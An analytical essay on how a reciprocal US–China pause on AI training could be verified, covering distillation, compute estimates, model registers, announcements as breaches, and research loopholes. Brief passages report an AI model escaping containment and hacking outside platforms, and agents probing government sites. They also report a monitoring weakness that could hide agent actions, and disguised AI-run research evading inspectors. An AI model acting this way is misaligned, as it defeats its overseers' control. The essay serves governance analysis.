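In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and gave no release date for it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its new ‘Astra’ AI model made breakthroughs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had credited ten results to Astra on 1 August. Customers could not use that model until about a month later. In May OpenAI had announced the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which also came from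 an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

If a pause had begun the day after the October publication, OpenAI could have released that model in April 2027 without training anything in between. To Beijing, the release would have looked like a leap made during the pause. The manuscripts would have been good evidence that a model with those abilities existed before the pause, but they would not have shown that the April model was the same one, because OpenAI could have trained it further over the winter.

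A sudden leap in capability six months into a pause is probably more suspicious from a Chinese lab than from an American one, because Chinese labs tend to release models soon after finishing them. That could change if labs expected a pause, since they would have reason to finish several models early and release them one at a time.

A demonstration can also mislead about how good the model is. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. Nearly every October result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. An analyst in Beijing who had seen only the Navier–Stokes work could not have told whether OpenAI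 had a better model or had just spent more on inference.

The October results came from about 4,000 problems, so they also leave out many that the model presumably failed to solve. Some of the results were wrong. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. A government should at least confirm that a claimed ability is real before asking how the rival obtained it.

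### How much do Chinese labs gain from distillation?

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies in February of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba another 151 million exchanges made from May to July, according to a press report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the complaint an attempt to hold China back. Fudan University objects that the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body founded to study safety, now helps its members detect distillation, which was not part of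 its stated purpose. Neither point has much bearing on what Chinese labs gain from distillation.

Estimates of the gain vary, and IFP's figure of 6.5 months is among the more specific. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can probably cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. In one experiment, developers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

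Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open models, is more skeptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He considers DeepSeek's share of the exchanges in the February accusation, about 150,000, negligible. The other two accused companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese labs or that anyone can easily translate its effect into months of progress. Training on another model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and the best models also need large amounts of trial-and-error training on their own outputs.

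People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that such models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

Even the lower estimates would matter in a pause, because distillation uses so little training compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the formula gives

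6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report. If a lab used 400 billion tokens to train an existing model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, the total would be about 9 × 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve that run, but it would still be below the draft's cap on further training. The formula leaves out whatever it took to train the teacher.

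If China said it had built its new model by distilling American ones, Washington could check the American companies' records. A surge of suspicious accounts before the release would support that explanation. The accounts might not lead back to the lab, though, because ChinaTalk describes a gray market that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies. If the records showed nothing unusual, forbidden training would become more likely. Beijing could not check as easily whether an American lab had learned from a Chinese model with open weights, because the lab could run that model on its own computers.

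The Chinese lab might not want to offer the explanation, since that would mean admitting it had violated an American company's terms of service. An agreement could bar parties from using such an admission for any other purpose, but American companies would probably oppose that.

American safeguards against distillation, if they hold, would also make distillation a less convincing excuse for a rival's leap in capability. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Distillation is also a better excuse for catching up than for overtaking, since American models would have stopped improving during the pause too. But Lambert points out that student models sometimes surpass their teachers. Anthropic's Sonnet, which had learned from the larger Opus, was once the better model.

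### Can outsiders estimate the training compute?

A government could try to estimate directly how much compute went into the new model instead of guessing among explanations. The usual rule of thumb estimates training compute from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. If the weights are open, anyone can count the parameters, but the developer still has to disclose the number of tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens.

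Analysts have to infer a closed model's size from clues such as how fast it produces text. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but calls this a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and that the additional training took little compute. Scher and colleagues note that only some models have confident estimates, and Epoch AI's table of model scores lists no training compute for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

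Errors in a model's size and token count compound in the estimate of its training compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst knows each to within a factor of three. If the two errors are independent, the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√2 ≈ 4.7. For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could then be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, so the estimate would not settle an accusation that a developer had exceeded a cap of 10²⁶.

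Analysts can also estimate how much computation a lab's chips could have done. From 1 January to 1 July, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ useful operations. This is a maximum, since some of the chips were probably serving customers. The estimate is more useful for ruling out a forbidden run than for proving one. If the lab's chips could not have completed the run in that time, the model must have another explanation, unless the lab has chips that nobody knows about.

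A model's abilities are the least reliable basis for estimating how much compute was used to train it. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Suppose that the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Half a year of progress then reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. If distillation saves another factor of four (an assumed value for Epoch's "several-fold"), a legal run in July could produce a model that would have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January without distillation. An analyst who relied on January's compute requirements would wrongly accuse the lab of using seven times the permitted compute.

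### A register of existing models

Most of the innocent explanations would be easier to check if both sides recorded their models on the day the pause began. Each lab could file a cryptographic fingerprint of every model it had, including unreleased and half-trained ones. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the number, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. China could therefore prove later that it had a certain model on 1 January without showing it to the United States beforehand.

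When the July model appeared, the lab would say which registered model it came from. If the fingerprints matched, the lab had not trained the model since January, and any improvement came from tools or inference. If the fingerprints differed, an inspector could compare the two models' parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, so a fine-tuned model should resemble its predecessor, while a model trained from scratch would not.

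The register would need supporting evidence for models trained further during the pause. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a record of what their chips do. A verifier could then repeat parts of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust and check whether the results match. No such data center exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart call getting both sides to trust one "a tall order".

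It is also hard to show that the model under inspection is the one the public is using. Scher and Thiergart propose secure areas inside chips that run only code both parties have approved, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The check is easier with open weights, because inspectors can download the published file and calculate the fingerprint themselves.

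A lab could also leave a model out of the register, perhaps to conceal how far ahead it was. To discourage this, the terms would have to presume that any unregistered model was trained during the pause. Large models matter even if they are never released, because a lab can use them to train smaller ones. The register would not stop this, but it would let inspectors ask whether a surprisingly good small model had been trained using a large one that existed before the pause.

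### The rival that releases nothing

A government that broke the pause could secretly use the forbidden model for military planning, cyberattacks or further AI research, while letting its companies keep selling their old models. The public knows about the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results because OpenAI wanted people to know.

Early in a pause, a release might even be a sign of innocence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of rivals cheat, and that 40% of honest rivals release a much stronger model in the first six months, because they had one waiting, while only 20% of cheaters do. The chance that a rival that releases one is cheating is

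(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 0.026,

about half what it was before the release. After two years, honest labs should have few finished models left. If only 2% of honest rivals released a much stronger model in a later six-month period, and cheaters still did so 20% of the time, the chance would be 34%. A leap in the third year should therefore worry the other side much more than the same leap in the first.

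An accident may still expose a hidden model. One of OpenAI's models broke out of containment during testing in 2026 and hacked into outside platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, The Indian Express reported. But a government can't count on such accidents, and if it watched only releases, it would mostly investigate honest labs. It would need the same chip records and inspections whether or not anyone released anything.

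### An inquiry or a breach?

Under a rule against training, the release of a new model should open an inquiry but not establish a breach. The lab could have a fixed time, say 30 days, to identify the registered model it started from and hand over the records of any later training. Inspectors would then test the old and new models under the same conditions. A finding of breach would require evidence about the training, such as records of a run above the cap or unexplained chip time long enough for such a run. Refusing to answer could breach the duty to cooperate even if the lab had done no forbidden training.

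Negotiators could instead forbid the release of any unregistered model above a certain size. Such a release would then be a breach in itself, with a clear date and public evidence, at least if the weights were open and anyone could measure the model's size. The rule would delay harmless updates until labs had registered them, and it would give a cheater another reason to keep its model secret.

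## Do public statements and investment pledges count as joining or breaking a pause?

A new model appears only after training ends, but governments and companies usually announce their plans publicly much earlier. A rival might announce that it has stopped, which could count as joining the pause, or that it will spend heavily on data centers, which could count as breaking it.

### What a rival must do besides saying it has stopped

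A public statement can create a legal duty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself to end its atmospheric nuclear tests, although no treaty required it to. French leaders, including the president, had said publicly that the tests would stop, and the court found that they had meant to commit the country. It added that such statements should be read narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. A government that publicly promised to pause might therefore have a legal duty to other states to do so, but the promise would not show that any lab had stopped.

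To show that, the government would first have to declare a baseline: its large clusters, the training runs in progress and the models its labs already have. Otherwise a lab could "cancel" a run it never planned to start. The government would also have to say which activities will stop and when, or a lab could stop one kind of training and expand another. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the baseline is accurate and that the activities have stopped.

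### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and neither pause would have met these conditions. The first followed the July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

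Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI said that the pause "did not halt all research". The August statement gives no number of chips or operations, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring the cut. Satellites would not have helped much. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. A run of that size needs roughly 140 MW, about a sixth of the IT power that Epoch AI now estimates for the Abilene site. OpenAI could also have lent the idle chips to customers, which would have hardly changed the site's power use.

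In September OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to 25 September and reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start on 20 September, five days before the date KQED gives.

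The end of the pause is more worrying for a rival. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If Beijing had stopped its own labs in response to the September announcement, they would have stayed idle for another 22 days without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, had access to OpenAI and found several weaknesses in its internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their review took place earlier in the year and concerned safeguards, so Beijing could not have used it to tell whether training had stopped.

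OpenAI's pauses were one company's safety measure rather than American restraint, even though an idle chip arguably slows American progress whatever the company's motive. OpenAI used the pauses to strengthen its systems so that it could resume training. It set no condition about China and decided by itself when to restart, and its pauses did not bind its competitors. Trump made his remark about not "putting on brakes", reported by CBS News, on 26 September, during the second pause. Washington could have turned the pause into American restraint by forbidding OpenAI to restart without notice and holding its competitors to the same rule.

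### The Texas pause

A government can also slow AI development for reasons unrelated to a rival. On 3 August 2026, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of all data center projects seeking a connection to the state's main grid and halted approvals until the audit was complete. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives his aims as protecting the grid, water supplies and local communities. The order covered cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. It probably did not cover sites that generated all their own power, so a lab with its own gas turbines might have kept building.

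In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers too. Watchdog groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still getting through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would review applications on paper. Some training could likewise continue after a national order to stop, which is one reason to inspect the sites as well as read the order.

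The agency resumed its reviews in November. SpaceX then received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium. If Beijing had counted Abbott's order as an American step toward a pause, it would have had to count the November permits as a breach and Hinojosa's moratorium as a return to compliance, which would have made Chinese policy depend on a Texas election.

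### From a boast to an order

Announcements that could count as breaking a pause range from a casual remark to an instruction to start work.

| Announcement | Example | Sensible treatment under a training pause |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's boast | Trump's remark about brakes | None |
| A national plan | The American AI plan of 2025, meant to speed up data center construction | A question, if the plan would require forbidden work |
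| A funding pledge | Stargate's $100 billion | A request for sites and dates |
| A signed contract | Anthropic's agreement to take over Colossus 1 | A declaration of the chips and their use |
| An order to begin | Khrushchev's decision to resume nuclear tests on 1 September 1961 | A response, if the order is for a forbidden act |

These cases differ in how much it would cost to abandon the plan and how close the plan is to a forbidden act. A company can abandon a boast at almost no cost. Under draft Texas rules, a project of 75 MW or more that gave up its place in the grid queue would get back only 20% of its remaining security deposit, so a developer that pays the deposit is probably more serious than one that only announces a project. But a developer may be serious about a plan that the pause allows. Anthropic's contract was good evidence that the company would use Colossus 1, but weak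 evidence of whether it would train models or serve customers there.

### How much of the announced investment gets built?

In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a data center venture that includes OpenAI and Oracle. It aimed to "immediately" spend $100 billion, according to O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*. Almost two years later, its first site, at Abilene, has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, which would cost about $32 billion at the 2025 price. This is only a rough guide, because newer chips give more computing per dollar and the buildings cost extra, but the first site probably accounts for well under half of the pledge. An analyst in Beijing who took "immediately" literally would have overestimated American computing power, but ignoring the pledge would have meant missing the site where OpenAI carried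 out its largest training run so far.

Requests to connect to the Texas grid are even less realistic. They total 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, while the grid's record hourly demand is 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. The data center requests alone are nearly five times that record. Many of these projects will never be built. Local opponents also blocked or delayed 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

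Chinese plans also fall short, sometimes at a late stage. Mainland data centers can't use the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong until Beijing approves the imports. At Horinger, builders cleared three zones, but one never received heavy cooling.

A government may overstate its plans to attract investors, take credit for jobs, look strong before a negotiation or discourage its rival from competing at all. When Trump returned from Asia in November, he claimed "unmatched economic and diplomatic strength", although KJZZ found that the trip had produced mostly agreements to keep talking. A government may also have reason to understate its plans. The Brussels Times cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed data center construction, so an American politician may now prefer to say less about new projects, and a year with few announcements would not show that building had slowed.

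### When words alone are a breach

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty, meaning that it refuses to be bound without a lawful ground for leaving. Suppose China had signed a binding pause and its foreign ministry wrote to Washington that it would no longer observe the training limit from 1 March. Unless China had used the exit clause, that letter could be a breach before any lab started a training run. Khrushchev's statement in August 1961 that nuclear tests would resume was similarly clear, but the test moratorium was a pledge rather than a treaty.

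A refusal to keep to the limit counts as repudiation only if it is clear and comes from someone who can speak for the state, such as a president or foreign minister. "China will lead the world in AI" is not a repudiation, because a country can try to lead and still keep to a limit on training. Criticizing a proposal is not a repudiation either. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call to pace AI development as fearmongering, The Brussels Times reports, but China had made no commitment that it could repudiate. A statement such as "this limit no longer serves American interests" is harder to classify because it could be a refusal or the start of a renegotiation.

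Preparing for a forbidden act is also different from committing it. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube together. After Hungary abandoned its part, Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory, and in May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992, not when it did the building work, so Hungary's notice had come too early. By the same reasoning, building a data center would not breach a treaty that limits only training, even if officials had said openly what they might do there.

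### Should announcements count anyway?

The argument for counting public statements and investment pledges is that they may be the only early warning. About 19 months passed between the Stargate announcement and the release of Astra, far longer than the American lead of roughly seven months. If a state does forbidden training inside an existing data center, outsiders may see no physical sign of it. A government that ignored its rival's stated plans until it had proof of training could lose most of the time it had to respond.

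But leaders often address their own voters, and a rival can choose which sentence to quote. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and also said "we have to be careful", according to VOA. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent announces a shared limit on military AI and insists in the same interview that American labs must keep their lead. China's state news agency gave a more general account of the meeting, saying Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An official could use these remarks to argue for either restraint or racing. Public talk may also differ from private policy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks on guardrails that took place while Trump was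 rejecting them in public.

Penalizing announcements would also mainly punish governments that are open about their plans. A government that meant to cheat could say nothing, and honest governments would learn to do the same, so rivals would lose the early warning that announcements provide. Announcements are therefore more useful as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a breach.

### A duty to explain

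A pause agreement could require each government to explain certain announcements. For example, if officials or a company announced a data center above 100 MW, or said that restricted training would resume, the other side could ask for the site, the owner, the number of chips and their intended use. The government would have 14 days to reply in writing. These figures are invented, but the size threshold matters because two weeks might be enough for a handful of very large sites but not for hundreds. After three months, 93% of 465 projects had answered the Texas audit's questions about their power supply, water use and owners.

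An explanation can take as little effort as the original announcement, so the inspectors would need the right to check it. A false answer or a refusal to answer would breach the duty to explain, even if nobody had started a forbidden run. If a government's statement might repudiate the agreement, the agreement could require the other side to ask in writing whether that government still considered itself bound. A leader who had spoken carelessly could then correct the record within a few days.

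The two governments could raise such questions through the incident channel they agreed to in September, but it is not yet ready. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement gave no starting date and left unclear what information each side would share. The text of a pause would need to specify both and require each side to give notice before restarting, so that neither learns three weeks late that the other is training again.

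## Which research, fine-tuning and inference would a training pause leave unclear?

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research during its August pause. If two governments banned only large training runs, their companies could do the same, and AI would keep improving without anyone breaking the rules.

### How quickly better algorithms weaken a cap

The MIRI draft caps legal runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a run at that cap would do what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

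Other estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale. It measures how much extra compute helped within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of six a year, or nine when following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. But the Llama families give very different answers, so the range around the estimate of six is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would leave the cap as strict as when it was set, while a factor of 50 would let a legal run after three years match one that used more than 10²⁹ FLOP with the original algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six, from a 2024 study.

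*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives lower figures. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations, added published estimates for those they had not tested, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. They think most of the remainder came from innovations that help more as runs get larger, above all the transformer. They estimate a gain of 2.1-fold a year when they account for the actual yearly growth in compute.

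| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Years until it matches a 10²⁶ run | Cap that would cancel three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| 2.1-fold | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 9-fold | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

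The 1.5-fold figure is a weak guide, because it comes from runs about a billionth the size of the cap. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains depend on growing compute, a cap would slow research as well as training. Researchers might not notice an idea that helps only in runs above the cap.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger, and that under a long-term limit they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. Negotiators therefore can't count on the slower rates of progress.

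Some of this progress would only reproduce what older models can already do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows that better algorithms may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than they create new ones. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so under a cap of 10²⁴, newly trained models could take several years to match those that existed when the pause began. But developers could also improve the old models instead of starting from scratch.

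### What counts as training?

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is broader than what most people mean by "training", but it still leaves gaps.

| Activity | Is it training? | Does its compute count? | Do the rules add successive runs together? | What could a rival see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
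| Research on algorithms | Only experiments that change a model's parameters | For those experiments | No stated rule | Papers, hiring, and later a better model |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, but it is unclear how much of it | No stated rule | Code and data above 10²² FLOP, very little below |
| Longer inference | No | No | Does not apply | Busy chips, but not the reason |
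| Synthetic data | Making it, no; training on it, yes | For the training only | No stated rule | The data, if inspectors review the run |
| AI systems doing research | Only experiments that change a model's parameters | For those experiments | No stated rule | The systems' work, if the operator shows it |

The draft has no rule for counting successive training runs, which could bring two honest governments into conflict. It caps further training of old models at 10²³ FLOP and requires a report above 10²². Suppose a Chinese lab has a model from before the pause and updates it every week with reinforcement learning on new problems. Each update takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a week of computation on 21 H100s, which is below the reporting threshold. After a year, the updates total 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the cap.

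Beijing counts 52 runs, each with its own data, start and end, and each half the size that requires a report. By that count, the lab did nothing it had to report. Washington counts one run, and points out that the draft's definition includes "iterative self-play" and large searches over training settings, both of which consist of many smaller computations. By that count, the lab secretly exceeded the cap by a factor of 2.6, and the draft would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft's wording allows both readings, and no inspection of the chips could decide between them.

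The parties could settle this in advance by agreeing to count all the training on a model since the pause began, including training on earlier versions of it. The lab would then reach the cap in week 20. The parties should keep a separate total for each copy, because thousands of people may fine-tune their own copies of an open model, and none of them can know how much training the others have done.

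### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at problems are inference, while learning from them is training. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes roughly 6. In an invented example, a model makes 64 attempts at each problem, all the same length, and learns from 4 of them. Per parameter and per token of attempt length, the learning takes 4 × 6 = 24 operations and the attempts take 64 × 2 = 128. A run might therefore come to 2 × 10²² FLOP if only the learning counts, which is well within the cap, but to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if the attempts count too, which is over the cap and so illegal.

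The draft's definition covers the whole process of optimizing the parameters, so the attempts probably count. But a lab could have a model write its attempts one day and train on the good ones the next. The attempts would then be synthetic data, or training material produced by an AI system, and the draft has no rule for counting the compute used to make it. Ho and colleagues, who measure AI progress, left distilled models out of their estimate because distillation and synthetic data add compute that doesn't appear in the final training run.

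This also weakens one way of telling training from inference. Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between groups of chips, but the chips could still generate text. In the invented example, about 84% of the operations could run on chips that inspectors had restricted to inference.

### Inference and AI systems that do research

Longer inference is the clearest example of increasing a model's ability without training it further. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved ability about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost much more to run. A cap on training doesn't limit that spending. The MIRI draft would let anyone run an old model for longer, but it would also restrict research into better inference algorithms. A developer could therefore legally use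 a known method on ten times as many chips, but might not be allowed to invent a method that needed only the original number.

Inference becomes much harder to distinguish from development when the old model is good enough to do AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up to the MIRI draft, its lead author Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project currently needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI systems can replace the experts.

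A lab could run thousands of copies of an existing model to look for better training methods, and its power use would look like that of a lab serving customers. Inspectors could ask the operator to screen what the models read and write for forbidden research. Scher notes that many companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, but users can disguise their requests, and it is much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything. Screening would also miss research run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

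A fixed cap on training compute may limit how far such research can go. In one deliberately extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, even a sudden leap in AI-led research would stall under the cap. The limit would be weaker if algorithms can be adapted to small training runs, but nobody has tested this with AI systems doing the research.

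### Restricting research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues would close the gap by restricting research. They say this is normally a bad idea but give three reasons for it. First, ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. Second, a sudden discovery could make the cap inadequate with little warning. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly matter.

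Under their draft, nobody could fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could watch. They would also track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors inside organizations that once developed frontier AI or now do similar work.

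This depends on only a small number of people knowing how to advance the frontier. The top AI companies have an estimated 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. Tracking jobs might reveal that 40 experts had left their companies in the same month for an unknown employer, but it wouldn't reveal research that one professor was doing at home.

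Research can also use too few chips to detect easily. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can perform 10²¹ useful operations in under four days. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Testing whether an idea still works at a large scale takes far more computing power, so a secret project would be easier to catch at that stage.

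Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most promising against secret projects. For known organizations, he favors automated review of their code. He would also have inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in any training on monitored chips. A secret group might still make a discovery but couldn't use it on a large declared cluster without showing its code.

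Interviews are easier to arrange, but a researcher loyal to the project can lie, and scientists have not established that polygraphs work reliably as screening tools. Auditors see only the organizations where they have an office. Tests of finished models are also inconclusive. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months, but on average it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

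Restrictions could still slow research a great deal. Scher informally guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. If progress were proportional to effort (a crude assumption), a tenth of the effort would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 12%, and after three years a legal run would be equivalent to only 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a single discovery by a small group could undo this slowdown.

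### Freedom, surveillance and safety research

A ban on publishing certain ideas would face legal challenges in the United States. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, in a field where researchers routinely publish their methods and code.

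The checks would be intrusive too. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, overseen by inspectors, and secure offices where researchers may not bring their phones. He warns that governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A Chinese engineer who had criticized the government might reasonably fear an interview about "restricted research", and American companies would worry that Chinese auditors were there to copy their work.

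Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could gain unprecedented power by controlling superintelligence. Only those who expect superintelligence soon will find that persuasive. A government that wanted a pause to protect jobs, for example, would have little reason to accept the surveillance. Baker and colleagues avoid much of the problem by limiting their verification proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but the proposals then don't cover small-scale research.

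Safety research is difficult to exempt because it often resembles capability research. For example, Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, to make models less harmful. Gundlach and colleagues include it among the "capability-enabling methods" that make models more useful. The United States could classify a new version of it as safety work while China classified it as a forbidden improvement, with both citing the same experiments. Even testing a model for dangerous abilities may involve fine-tuning it to bring those abilities out.

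The MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but its list of restricted research contains no general exemption for safety. If the body interpreted the restrictions broadly, it could block the alignment research meant to make ending the pause possible. If it interpreted them narrowly, a lab could continue much of its old work under a new name. Registering research plans would help, because a lab could get a ruling before starting work and the other side would know what had been approved.

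### Lowering the cap instead

The other answer is to leave research free and lower the compute cap as algorithms improve. This has an advantage for a reciprocal pause, since neither side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement by publishing a paper. The parties could lower the cap on a set schedule, or they could test newly trained models each year to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. The MIRI draft provides for such tests, but it also restricts research.

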